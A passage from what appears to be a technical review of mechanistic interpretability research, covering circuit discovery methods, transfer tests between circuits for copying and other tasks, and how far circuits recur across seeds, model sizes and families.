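Fine-tuning changed when the model used the heads. Most pretrained models already followed cues in plain text, but in chat format they seldom answered correctly in the first place. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on about 200 ordinary assistant examples without cues was enough to make it follow cues in chats as often as a model fine-tuned on 939,000 examples. Even without fine-tuning, adding eight turns of unrelated dialogue before the question raised the rate from 22% to 69% on a set of questions chosen because a fully trained model had followed the cues on them. The same dialogue without chat roles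 did not increase the influence of cues. A change in format alone can therefore affect how strongly a model responds to information in the prompt, even when its weights stay the same.

Reinforcement learning then made cues more influential in 12 of 13 comparisons. In two models, the researchers swapped the attention patterns of six middle layers between the versions before and after reinforcement learning. This moved the effect of a suggested answer 61% to 73% of the way to the other version's level, so most of the change came from where these layers attended. The findings apply mainly to multiple-choice questions, since the same heads played only a modest role when models answered freely.

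Other studies find that some components do change. In *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), new attention heads became part of the circuits for mathematical reasoning in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model after further training. Reinforcement learning added far fewer heads than fine-tuning on examples or on the outputs of a stronger model. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compares how reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on examples changed an existing circuit when a three-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to answer science questions. In most layers, more heads stayed in the circuit than left it after reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning removed heads from the circuit in every layer, especially the middle and late ones.

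The neuron scores from mixture-of-experts models show a similar pattern. Zhou and colleagues ranked neurons by importance before and after each training stage. Fine-tuning on examples changed the rankings more than any other stage after pretraining, with before-and-after correlations of 0.97 in OLMoE and 0.85 in Instella, another open model family. In later stages, the correlations exceeded 0.99. Between OLMoE's first and last pretraining checkpoints, the correlation was only 0.34. Pretraining thus accounts for most of the organization these scores capture, and a study of a pretrained model is a reasonable guide to the final one. Researchers still need to repeat the tests in chat format, because later training can change when a circuit is active without changing the circuit itself.

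### How far the evidence reaches closed models

Of these methods, only Anthropic's attribution graphs have been applied to a closed commercial model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues approximated the MLP blocks of Claude 3.5 Haiku with interpretable features and traced how the features active on one prompt contribute to one another and to the answer. The resulting graph is an estimate, so they tested parts of it by suppressing or adding features in the original model.

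Several graphs contained parallel pathways. When the model added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the size of the sum while another determined its last digit. When it named the capital of the state containing Dallas, one pathway went through Texas and another led directly from Dallas to Austin. The second example is closer to the blended view because each of its pathways could produce the answer alone, whereas the two addition pathways are parts of one method.

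The graphs also showed features shared between kinds of text. When asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, the model used many of the same features for the meaning and separate ones for the language of the answer. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high as in a smaller model. Larger models may therefore share more features across languages, although Mahaut and Franzon's results on repetition suggested more separation in larger models.

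Lindsey and colleagues obtained a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their attribution graphs also leave out how attention heads choose where to attend, the step that distinguishes an induction head from other heads, so the graphs are better suited to studying recall and reasoning than copying.

| Method | What it measures | Does it change the model? | Largest model discussed here |
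|---|---|---|---|
| Refined local learning coefficient | How precisely a component's weights must be set for given data | Small random changes to weights | Two-layer transformer |
| Susceptibility | How a component would respond to more data of one kind | Small random changes to weights | Pythia, 1.4 billion parameters |
| Trained readout | Which tokens a head's output favours | No | Pythia, 6.9 billion |
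| Routing and neuron scores | Which experts and neurons are most active | No, but deleting neurons does | Qwen, 35 billion |
| Replacing head outputs | How much a behaviour depends on chosen heads | Yes | Gemma, 9 billion |
| Attribution graphs | How features contribute to an answer | Only in follow-up tests | Claude 3.5 Haiku, size undisclosed |

Claude 3.5 Haiku dates from 2024, and several generations of closed models have followed it. None of these studies compares code, news and dialogue inside a current closed model. All the methods in the table require access to a model's weights or internal activity, so only a closed model's developers, or people they authorize, can make that comparison.

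## How to test whether two circuits are two mechanisms

A model can rely more on certain heads, experts and neurons for one kind of text than for another and still use the same algorithm for both, because two circuits with different parts can do the same computation. Circuits that share parts can also do different computations. A 2026 study by Franco and colleagues found an attention head that kept its role across differently worded prompts but carried different signals in each.

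How much two circuits seem to differ also depends on how finely researchers describe them. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) measured the overlap between circuits for different tasks, defined as the number of parts they share divided by the number found in either. With one discovery method, the overlap between whole components in Gemma-2 models ranged from 0.62 to 1.00, and a Boolean logic task and a task about names in a sentence had identical circuits. Between individual neurons, the overlap was at most 0.19 in any model, except for two tasks from the same benchmark.

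A model can also have spare routes to the same answer. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that one task can then have several faithful circuits that share few connections. Suppose that the right answer's score is always at least $\gamma$ above any other, and that two sets of connections contribute amounts to each score that differ by less than $\gamma/2$. Swapping one set for the other changes each score by less than $\gamma/2$, so the right answer stays ahead. The theorem treats the contributions as additive and assumes that two such sets exist, so experiments are needed to find out whether a particular model contains them.

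### How an algorithm finds a circuit

Automated circuit discovery treats a transformer as a graph of attention heads and MLP blocks, much as Gibson and colleagues did with their small networks. Each edge carries one component's output to a later component. ACDC, one of the algorithms, needs prompts in pairs: a clean prompt $x$ and a corrupted version $\tilde x$ that lacks the information needed for the task. To test an edge, it replaces the signal along that edge with the signal from the corrupted prompt. It removes the edge $e$ from the current circuit $C$ if the model's predictions stay close to the original ones:

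$$\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_{\text{full}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_{C\setminus\{e\}}(\cdot \mid x,\tilde x)\bigr) < \tau.$$

KL measures how far one set of predicted probabilities is from another, and a higher threshold $\tau$ produces a smaller circuit.

The resulting circuit depends on the order in which the algorithm removes edges. If either of two edges is sufficient, the algorithm can remove one but must then keep the other. Small differences between prompts can determine which edge it keeps, so two runs may return different circuits for a single mechanism.

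### Seventy-five circuits for copying

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu et al., 2026) tested whether models copy rare and common words by different mechanisms. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again. The model had to predict the target. The researchers drew all the words in a prompt from one of four frequency bands, whose centres ranged from about 2 to 100 occurrences per million tokens, and matched the bands for word length. A fifth condition mixed the bands in proportion to word frequency. The researchers ran ACDC on five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using three fresh sets of prompts per condition, and obtained 75 circuits.

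Most of the difference between circuits came from repeating the search with new prompts. In the largest model, circuits from different bands had an average overlap of 0.37, but two circuits from the same band had an overlap of only 0.39. Across the five models, sharing a band raised the overlap by 0.013 to 0.032. A study with one circuit per band could not have detected this, and its circuits would have looked specialized because they overlapped little between bands and were larger for rare words.

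Bayat Makou and colleagues then ran each circuit on the other bands. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for the two rarer bands scored 92% on the more common words, while circuits for the two more common bands scored 72% on the rarer words. The gap was about five points in Pythia-410M. The researchers attribute the gap to circuit size, since the larger circuits contained most of the smaller ones' edges.

To find out what the differing edges do, they started from a strict core, the edges present in all five conditions, and added the edges specific to one band. Transfer efficiency compares the resulting gains in accuracy:

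$$\text{transfer efficiency} = \frac{\text{average gain on the other bands}}{\text{gain on the band where the edges were found}}.$$

An efficiency of 100% means the added edges help every band equally, and one near 0% means they help only their own. In Pythia-1.4B, the added edges raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own band and 0.733 on the others, an efficiency of 97%. The other models had efficiencies between 81% and 96%. The gains equal the whole gap between the strict core and the complete circuits, so the added edges probably include everything outside the core, not just edges unique to one band. Circuits for rare words often did better on common words than on rare ones, so the averages partly hide the weaker transfer in the other direction.

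A larger core, of edges present in at least three of the five conditions, provides better evidence for one mechanism. In all four models above 70 million parameters, this core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance, so a single set of edges was nearly enough for both rare and common words. In Pythia-1.4B, all 25 heads with the attention pattern of an induction head were already in the strict core.

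Bayat Makou and colleagues got similar results on a second task, choosing "are" over "is" after "The curtains near the scaffold". Transfer efficiency was between 94% and 99%, although circuits for rare nouns were not consistently larger. On the copying task, a discovery method that estimates each edge's effect from gradients selected quite different edges, but its circuits also had no consistent advantage on their own band.

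These results concern how the models copy, not how often. With random words, the models had nothing to recall, so they could succeed only by copying. In ordinary text, a model could still recall common words and copy rare ones, as the experiments on frequency skew would lead us to expect, while using the same circuit whenever it copied.

### The smallest difference the test could detect

The researchers calculated that a circuit's advantage on its own band had to be at least 0.013 to 0.026 in accuracy, depending on the model, for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That is about one to three extra correct answers per hundred prompts. The test would often miss a smaller advantage.

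Advantages of 0.016 to 0.029 appeared in all five models. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute these to replacing disabled signals with ones from corrupted prompts, because the advantage disappeared when they set the disabled signals to zero instead. But using zeros also reduced the accuracy of the three largest models to almost nothing, so no advantage could have appeared in those models. When they used average signals, the advantage in Pythia-1.4B was 0.048, larger than before but not statistically significant. A small amount of specialization is therefore still possible.

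Predictions also settled later for rare words than for common ones. When the researchers read out a provisional prediction after each layer, it settled on the final answer 78% to 90% of the way through the network for rare words and 61% to 72% for common ones. They could not explain the delay, but it also occurred when the models ran with only the extracted circuits.

### Edge-level and source-level evaluation

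A circuit's score depends on which edges researchers leave intact when they test it. In edge-level evaluation, only the selected edges carry signals from the clean prompt. In source-level evaluation, every component with at least one selected outgoing edge keeps all its outgoing edges. If a head has 100 outgoing edges and the circuit includes three, edge-level evaluation keeps three and source-level evaluation keeps 100.

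The difference was largest in Pythia-1.4B, where the strict core scored 0.12 at edge level and about 0.97 at source level. In the smallest model, the difference was 0.22. Judged only at source level, the Pythia-1.4B core would seem to explain nearly all of the copying, although most of the copying depends on edges outside it. Transfer tests have the same problem. A circuit found on code might seem to work on prose only because the test has switched on edges that the circuit doesn't contain.

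### Swapping internal states

Transfer tests disable parts of a model. An interchange test instead runs the whole model on one prompt and replaces an internal vector with the corresponding vector from a second prompt. If the model uses the same internal code for both prompts, it should give the second prompt's answer.

Bayat Makou and colleagues swapped the vector at the final position between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the inserted vector in at least 94% of cases, with almost no difference between same-band and different-band swaps. Swaps in the first three layers never had this effect, so the result depends on the layer.

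The swaps' success is weaker evidence for a shared mechanism than these figures suggest, because the swaps worked best in or near the last layer, where the vector may already contain the answer. A model that copied one word and recalled another could pass the same test, since both mechanisms must eventually produce an answer in a form the output layer can use. To compare the mechanisms, researchers need to swap an intermediate result, such as the record of the previous token that induction heads use.

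### A task with two known mechanisms

A method that finds one mechanism everywhere might be unable to detect two. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore built a task that requires two mechanisms and ran the same tests on it.

Each prompt contained a cue, six random tokens and a query that repeated one of the six. Under one cue, the network had to copy the token that followed the query's earlier occurrence. Under the other, it had to ignore the six tokens and give the query's partner from a fixed table of 512 pairs memorized in training. Two prompts that differed only in the cue could therefore have different right answers.

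The researchers trained ten small transformers, each with four layers, and seven learned both rules. Before looking for circuits, they checked whether each of the seven used separate components for the two rules. They disabled all attention heads in the last three layers and, in a separate test, all MLP blocks in those layers. In one network, disabling attention reduced accuracy on copying from 100% to 0% and left recall at 100%. Disabling the MLP blocks reduced recall to 20% and left copying at 99%. Six of the seven networks passed. The researchers excluded the seventh because it also used attention for recall.

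They had decided in advance what would count as detecting two mechanisms, and all six networks met the criteria.

| Comparison | Same rule, new prompts | Different rules |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between circuits | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Accuracy after transfer | almost unchanged | 0.58 |
| Transfer efficiency | | −0.06 |

An overlap of 0.14 would be expected from circuit size alone. The test offered only two answers, one from each rule, so guessing would score 0.50. The edges specific to one rule did not help with the other, whereas in the frequency experiments the added edges helped every band almost equally.

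The control shows that the method can detect two mechanisms when they exist, which makes the frequency result much more convincing. But it is an easy case, because copying is mainly in attention heads and recall mainly in MLP blocks. It does not show that the method could separate mechanisms that overlap as much as copying and the hybrid strategy that Singh and colleagues studied, which share their second-layer heads. It also does not show that the method would detect competing mechanisms that arise naturally in a pretrained model.

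### How one faithful circuit can contain two mechanisms

Discovery can also make the opposite mistake and merge two mechanisms into one circuit. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, demonstrated this by mixing prompts from different tasks. They calculated faithfulness as

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{full}) - m(\varnothing)},$$

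where $m$ is how far the right answer's score exceeds a wrong one's, and $\varnothing$ is the model with the whole circuit disabled. A circuit that matches the full model scores 1. Scores can exceed 1 if the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does, and they can fall below 0.

Their tasks included addition and entity binding. In entity binding, each prompt lists several items and the box each is in, and the model has to name the item in a given box. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with each circuit limited to 5% of the model's edges.

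| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The addition and entity-binding circuits fail on each other's prompts, but the mixed circuit works on both. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% are in both separate circuits, 15% are only in the addition circuit and 55% are only in the entity-binding circuit. The method averages each edge's importance over all prompts and keeps the highest-ranked edges, so a circuit it finds could contain two mechanisms.

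In GPT-2, a circuit found on mixed data reached 88% of the faithfulness of a circuit found only on prompts about names in a sentence, even when those prompts made up just 30% of the mixture. A circuit found on web text that is one-third code could therefore be faithful to code and prose without using the same mechanism for both.

With a cruder method of ranking edges, merging did not occur in two of nine pairs of tasks. In one of those pairs, the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding.

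### Variants of a single task

Rai and colleagues then asked whether one task can involve several mechanisms. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, the number of items or the kind of label, and found a circuit for each variant in up to three models. The transfer of circuit $C_i$ to the prompts $D_j$ of another variant counted as a failure if

$$f(C_j, D_j) - f(C_i, D_j) > \max(\epsilon_i, \epsilon_j).$$

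The left side measures how far the transferred circuit falls short of the circuit found on those prompts. Each $\epsilon$ estimates how much a circuit's score on its own variant would change with a different sample of test prompts.

| Task | Transferred both ways | One way | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names in a sentence | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
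| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total (136 pairs) | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The largest drop they highlight was in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on prompts that listed the contents of eight boxes. On questions about the eighth item, the circuit found on those questions scored 0.93, while the circuit for the first item scored 0.27. But on questions about the first item, the eighth item's circuit scored 1.22, while the first item's own circuit scored 0.80. A one-way failure like this does not show that the two circuits are separate mechanisms.

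One-way failures can also occur because one circuit is more complete than the other. In the same model, the circuit for the third item scored 1.05 on questions about the fifth, but the fifth item's own circuit scored only 0.75. The noise estimate covers variation between test prompts but not between discovery runs, so some of the 86 one-way results might change if the researchers repeated the search.

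Rai and colleagues regard the seven failures in both directions as their strongest evidence for different mechanisms. Four involve names, and three involve the item's position in entity binding. But most of these circuits still worked fairly well on the other variant. In GPT-2, switching between names such as "Mary" and labels such as "Person X" reduced faithfulness from 0.83 to 0.56 in one direction and from 0.73 to 0.60 in the other. In another of the failures, faithfulness fell from 0.98 to 0.92. These results fit a shared mechanism with some additional parts better than two separate mechanisms.

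The two papers' results on copying agree. In all nine pairs of sequence-completion variants, three in each of three models, the circuits transferred in both directions. The variants differed in how many earlier tokens the model had to match before it could copy the right one. Bayat Makou and colleagues also shortened their copying task by removing the ten words between the target and the repeated sequence. In Pythia-160M, the standard task's circuit scored 89% on the shorter version, compared with 83% for the shorter version's own circuit. The shorter version's circuit scored 80% on the standard task, compared with 92% for the standard circuit. The heads that Mahaut and Franzon found to be specific to one type of repetition may be an exception, but nobody has run a transfer test on them.

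Researchers can look for hidden mixtures of mechanisms by grouping prompts before they search for circuits. Rai and colleagues grouped prompts that relied on similar edges, without telling the algorithm which variant each prompt came from. The groups largely separated the variants in all seven pairs that failed the transfer test in both directions. The resulting circuits clearly specialized in different variants in four of those seven pairs, compared with two when prompts were grouped at random. For the other 129 pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping. Grouping can suggest where to look for a second mechanism, but researchers still need the transfer test to confirm it.

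### A procedure for code and prose

Researchers could combine these tests to compare code with prose, which nobody has done yet. The task has to be the same in both. For example, they could invent a name such as "Tavik Morlo", use it in a story and in a program, and later give the model "Tavik" so that it has to produce "Morlo". The name should be split into the same tokens in both prompts and appear the same number of times, with the same distance between occurrences. The full model should also do about equally well on both. In the corrupted prompts, a different name would replace the first "Tavik", so the model would have nothing to copy.

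ACDC keeps or removes an edge for the whole prompt, so it would not distinguish two mechanisms that used the same edge at different positions. Putting the names at the same positions in code and prose would make the remaining differences easier to interpret.

The search should then run several times in each domain, with new prompts each time. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend at least three runs, and at least five for models with a billion parameters or more. Finding one copying circuit in Pythia-1.4B took 13.9 hours, so five runs each for code and prose would take about 139 hours. Larger models would need a faster, gradient-based method.

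The next step is to test every circuit on both domains at the edge level. The scores below are invented. Each score is a circuit's accuracy as a share of the full model's, averaged over five runs.

| Circuit found on (invented scores) | Tested on code | Tested on prose |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Prose | 0.64 | 0.91 |

Suppose circuits from different runs in the same domain differ by up to 0.03. On prose, the code circuit scores $0.91 - 0.89 = 0.02$ below the prose circuit, so it transfers. On code, the prose circuit scores $0.92 - 0.64 = 0.28$ below the code circuit, so it does not transfer. Either code requires something extra, or the searches on prose left out edges that could have performed the task.

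A shared core can help decide between these explanations. To build it, the researchers would keep the edges that occur in at least six of the ten circuits, so each edge must appear in both domains. If this core scored about 0.90 on both code and prose, a single mechanism would be enough, despite the one-way failure. If it scored 0.90 on prose but 0.65 on code, and adding edges found only in the code circuits raised the code score to 0.92 without helping prose, the model would probably have a part specific to code.

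Other patterns would have different implications for the three views.

| Code circuit on prose (invented) | Prose circuit on code (invented) | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.89 | 0.90 | Fits the one-regime view, but also the blended view if both circuits contain the same mixture |
| 0.89 | 0.64 | A shared mechanism with an extra part for code, or incomplete prose circuits |
| 0.55 | 0.50 | Some shared parts and some specific to each domain, or a blend in different proportions |
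| 0.05 | 0.08 | Separate circuits, as the by-domain view predicts |

Even the last pattern would not prove that the algorithms differ. The model might have two induction circuits in different layers, one for code and one for prose, that copy in the same way. Researchers would have to examine what the heads in each circuit do.

To distinguish the one-regime view from the blended view, researchers would also need prompts that allow recall, such as a familiar phrase that occurs twice. They could then disable the copying heads. If accuracy fell from 0.95 to 0.50 in both code and prose, copying and recall would probably both contribute, which would support the blended view. If accuracy fell to zero in code but hardly changed in prose, the model would be copying in code and recalling in prose.

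An interchange test would check whether the copying circuits for prose and code use the same intermediate result. In a prose prompt, the previous-token heads record at "Morlo" that the previous token was "Tavik". Researchers could insert this record at an unrelated token in a code prompt and delete the code prompt's original record. If the induction heads used for code can read the record from prose, the model should copy the unrelated token.

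Finally, the procedure needs a positive control in the same model. Copying an invented name and recalling a well-known fact would be suitable, provided that disabling components first confirms that the model handles them separately. If the circuits for copying and recall then tested as interchangeable, the same result for code and prose would be weak evidence of a shared mechanism.

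## What to expect of shared circuits across models

Even if a transfer test showed that one model copies names in code and prose with the same circuit, a separately trained model might do it differently. Whether two models "share" a mechanism depends on what has to match. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley et al., 2024) distinguishes four kinds of universality. Two models may produce the same outputs, compute them by the same steps, hold the same information in their internal vectors, or contain individual components that do the same specialized jobs. For example, both might complete "Tavik" with "Morlo" by finding an earlier "Tavik" and copying the word that followed it, but one might use a single induction head and the other six. They would then use the same algorithm, but their components would match only loosely.

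### What thresholds predict

If a circuit forms only when it reduces loss enough to justify the capacity it uses, circuits that exceed that threshold by a wider margin should recur in more models. Suppose two models of the same size each train on 300 billion tokens, one with 5% code and the other with 30%. As in the earlier example of a shared circuit, the average saving is the saving on each kind of text, weighted by that text's share of the tokens. The savings below are invented, in bits per token, and the threshold is 0.010 for every circuit.

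| Pattern (invented numbers) | Saving on code | Saving on other text | Average with 5% code | Average with 30% code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a repeated name | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.115 | 0.190 |
| Matching a closing tag to its opening tag | 0.20 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.060 |
| Completing a rhyme | 0 | 0.012 | 0.0114 | 0.0084 |

Copying is at least eleven times above the threshold in both models, so it should form with any seed. The tag circuit should form reliably in the model with more code. In the other model it is at the threshold, so it would probably form with some seeds and not others, as induction heads did in Gibson and colleagues' networks at 94 chains. The rhyme circuit is slightly above the threshold in the model with less code and slightly below it in the model with more, because the extra code displaces other text.

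The extra capacity of larger models lowers the threshold. At a threshold of 0.005, all three circuits would form in both models, and the models would instead disagree on rarer patterns. The effect of training length is harder to predict. A longer run gives circuits that form slowly time to appear, but some small networks generalized first and memorized later, so two models could differ only because one trained for longer.

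All three views predict induction heads in both models, so finding them would not favour any view. The views differ on code. The one-regime view predicts that both models process it with the same algorithm. The by-domain view allows different algorithms if a 5% share of code is too little to put code in the same regime as a 30% share does. Under the blended view, disabling the copying heads would hurt predictions on code more in one model than in the other.

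A threshold predicts whether some mechanism will form for a pattern, but not which one. If several mechanisms would work equally well, models could differ even on a very common pattern.

### The same data with different seeds

The smallest difference between two training runs is the random seed, which sets the initial weights and often the order of the data. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with nine new seeds each. They measured agreement on multiple-choice questions with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two models agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. By the end of training, kappa between seeds was about 0.5. If questions have four options and both models choose each option equally often, a kappa of 0.5 means they give the same answer $0.25 + 0.5 \times 0.75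 = 62.5\%$ of the time.

Overall accuracy was much more consistent. Only two of the 50 runs were outliers, and both involved 410-million-parameter models whose training loss spiked suddenly. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal vectors also recovered linguistic information, such as parts of speech, about equally well across seeds. So models can encode the same grammatical categories and still answer many individual questions differently.

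Agreement peaked early in training, at about 0.7 after 1,000 updates, or two billion tokens, and then fell. That would fit the threshold account if the models learned the same common patterns first and diverged on rarer ones. But at the peak the models had only just stopped answering at random, and their agreement may come from a shared preference for frequent words.

Gurnee and colleagues looked for matching neurons in five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seed. They ran the models on 100 million tokens and, for each neuron in one model, found the most closely correlated neuron in each of the others. A search through thousands of neurons always finds some correlation, so they subtracted a baseline, which was the neuron's best correlation with random mixtures of neurons. In the medium-sized GPT-2, only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3%) had an average excess correlation above 0.5.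 The share was similar in Pythia-160M and about 4% in the small GPT-2.

Many of the matching neurons respond to common features, such as a particular word, a comma just before the current token, or the position in the text. Eighteen of the 26 letters of the alphabet had a neuron that responded to the letter and, more weakly, to tokens starting with it. This is roughly what thresholds predict, since common patterns should recur most. However, the researchers could test for letters and word forms more easily than for topics, which may have biased their list. Some matching neurons did respond to topics, including medical text and places in Canada.

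Two models could spread the same information over their neurons in different ways, so the low share does not mean that the other 99% of neurons have unrelated functions. The late layers also followed the same pattern in all five medium-sized models. Past the halfway point, more and more neurons raised the probability of a related set of tokens, such as years. Near the end, neurons that lowered such probabilities became much more common. Gurnee and colleagues found largely the same pattern in Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that over 80% of matching neurons still matched at later checkpoints, and that disabling them increased the loss significantly.

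Attention heads matter more for copying. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained 26 designs of small GPT-style models, most of them 50 times with different seeds. They compared the matrix $A$ of a head's attention weights on the same prompts. The stability of head $h$ in run $m$ is its similarity to the best match in the same layer, averaged over the other runs:

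$$S_h = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n \neq m}\,\max_{j}\;\overline{\cos}\bigl(A_h^{(m)}, A_j^{(n)}\bigr),$$

where the bar denotes an average over prompts. In a model with eight layers, average stability fell from about 1.0 in the first layer to 0.70 in the fifth, then rose again. The dip was larger in deeper models and on longer prompts.

These scores could overstate the similarity. Heads often put nearly all their attention on the first token, as Gurnee and colleagues note. Two heads that do this will match even if they differ in other ways. The scores also don't measure what a head writes after attending to a token, so they don't show whether the induction heads are among the stable ones. The vectors that pass between layers seemed more stable than the heads, but Bali and colleagues used a different similarity measure for the vectors, so the two results are only loosely comparable.

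Training the deeper models with weight decay made their attention heads clearly more stable than training them on the same data without it, while the models predicted text about equally well. How much models share components therefore depends partly on the optimizer, and a theory based only on the training text would not account for this.

### One algorithm in models of different sizes

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) compared Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion tokens of training. One of their four tasks was to complete sentences such as "When Ann and Tom went to the shop, Ann gave a drink to". The correct answer is "Tom", the name that occurs only once.

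Pythia-160M predicts "Tom" rather than the repeated name "Ann" in several steps. Induction heads respond to the repeated name, other heads use that information to steer attention away from "Ann", and "name-mover" heads then copy "Tom". "Copy suppression" heads also lower the probability of "Ann". To check whether a model depended on one of these steps, researchers disabled the relevant heads' input to the next step and divided the effect by that of disabling everything that could feed into that step. The scores were generally above 50% in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and above 70% for the heads that produce the answer. They stayed roughly constant during training once the circuit had formed.

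The heads performing each function changed during training. One head in Pythia-160M became a name mover after four billion tokens and abruptly stopped acting as one at about 30 billion, with no lasting loss of performance. Later in training, the main head for continuing sequences such as "Wednesday, Thursday" lost this function just as another head gained it. A researcher who looked for a particular head at a later checkpoint might wrongly conclude that the mechanism had disappeared.

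Tigges and colleagues took the list of steps from the smallest of these models, so the high scores show that larger models also depend on those steps, but they could use others as well. The larger models did use heads that detect duplicate tokens, which Pythia-160M's circuit lacked, and their circuits tended to have more components. All four tasks were simple enough for small models, so they are probably far above any threshold, and the researchers warn that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms.

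### Comparisons between model families

Even the same type of component can have a different effect in another model family. In the original study of the names task, which used GPT-2, copy suppression heads made the right name less likely. In Pythia, Tigges and colleagues found that these heads helped by making the wrong name less likely. Checking only whether both families have such heads would not reveal this difference.

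*Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) reports that the overlap between circuits in GPT-2 and Pythia was 0.71 for modular arithmetic, 0.54 for factual questions and 0.43 for Winograd problems, which ask what a pronoun refers to. Between Llama models with 7 and 70 billion parameters, the overlap on the same tasks was 0.82, 0.74 and 0.67. The order is plausible, but the method pairs features with correlated activity before counting shared connections, which could inflate the overlap. The figures are also hard to interpret without knowing how much two circuits found in the same model would overlap. For Bayat Makou and colleagues' copying circuits in Pythia-1.4B, that overlap was only about 0.39.

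The discovery method can affect which circuit is found more than the task does. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, two methods applied to the same task in the same model produced circuits with an average overlap of 0.23, while one of those methods, applied to two different tasks, produced circuits with an overlap of 0.56. With that method, disabling another task's circuit reduced a task's accuracy almost as much as disabling its own, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points. Circuits from two models could therefore look alike just because both contain general-purpose MLP blocks. A useful control would check whether one model's circuit for names resembles the other model's circuit for names more than it resembles the other model's circuit for addition.

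Comparing features instead of components raises a different problem. *What, Where, and How* (2026), a study of code models, points out that a sparse autoencoder's features are specific to one model, so researchers do not know in advance which feature in one model corresponds to which in another.

Models may also divide a task differently. In all three of their models, Rai and colleagues found variants of the names task whose circuits did not transfer in either direction, but they found such variants of entity binding only in Qwen2.5-7B. If researchers test one variant in the first model and a different one in the second, they may mistake a difference between prompts for a difference between models.

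### Clocks and pizzas

Small networks that add numbers on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2, once seemed to be a clear counterexample to universality. The networks represent a number $a$ as a point on a circle, at the angle $\theta_a = 2\pi f a/n$, where $n$ is the number of positions and $f$ is how many times the numbers wrap around the circle. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes two ways to combine two such points. The Clock algorithm adds the angles:

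$$\bigl(\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b),\ \sin(\theta_a+\theta_b)\bigr).$$

The Pizza algorithm adds the two points as vectors, which gives

$$2\cos\!\left(\tfrac{\theta_a-\theta_b}{2}\right)\left(\cos\tfrac{\theta_a+\theta_b}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{\theta_a+\theta_b}{2}\right).$$

With $n=12$ and $f=1$, the number 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. The Clock algorithm adds the angles to get 420°, which is the same as 60°, or 2 o'clock. The Pizza algorithm adds the vectors to get one of length 1 at 210°, and later layers have to double that angle to reach 420°. The Pizza algorithm fails for 9 and 3, which are opposite each other and cancel out, so a network that uses it also needs circles with other values of $f$.

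In *The Clock and the Pizza*, networks trained on the same task switched sharply between the Clock and Pizza algorithms as their width and attention strength changed. This suggested that details of the architecture could determine the algorithm. The networks also often contained several imperfect copies of the Pizza algorithm in parallel.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, a later paper, disputes this and argues that both types of network approximate the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem implies, for example, that a number from 0 to 11 is determined by its remainders after division by 3 and by 4, so if the remainders are 2 and 3, the number must be 11. In a network with $n=59$, a group of neurons with $f=15$ responds to numbers about $59/15 \approx 3.9$ apart. Other groups respond at different spacings, and the right answer gets the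 most support overall. The paper found this pattern in one of the original Pizza networks and in a Clock network.

*On the geometry and topology of representations* compared the networks' internal vectors. In two of the networks released with the original study, one of each type, the first layer's vectors for a given $f$ lay almost entirely in a plane and formed the disc that vector addition produces. Tests on hundreds of newly trained networks gave nearly the same result for both attention designs, so the supposed Clock networks were also adding vectors. Networks that received the two numbers side by side formed a torus (a ring-shaped surface) in four dimensions. The disc is a flattened version of this torus, and the paper argues that all these networks convert their representation into the answer in the same way.

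The torus and disc networks thus share an algorithm but not identical representations. Whether they count as using one algorithm depends on the level of description, since their first layers do different things. The distinction between memorizing and generalizing in the Markov experiments still holds after the revision, because those algorithms make different predictions on new chains. Clock and Pizza, by contrast, are two accounts of networks that give the same answers. Induction heads and task vectors are a closer parallel to Clock and Pizza, because a Markov network can generalize with either.

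### Addition in language models

The disagreement remains for ordinary addition in language models. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) concludes that three models use the Clock algorithm. The models represent numbers as a helix, a curve that circles while moving steadily in one direction, so it encodes both periodic properties, such as the last digit, and size. In the model the paper examined in most detail, MLP blocks in layers 14 to 18 combine the helices of $a$ and $b$ into a helix for $a+b$, which layers 19 to 27 then convert into an answer.

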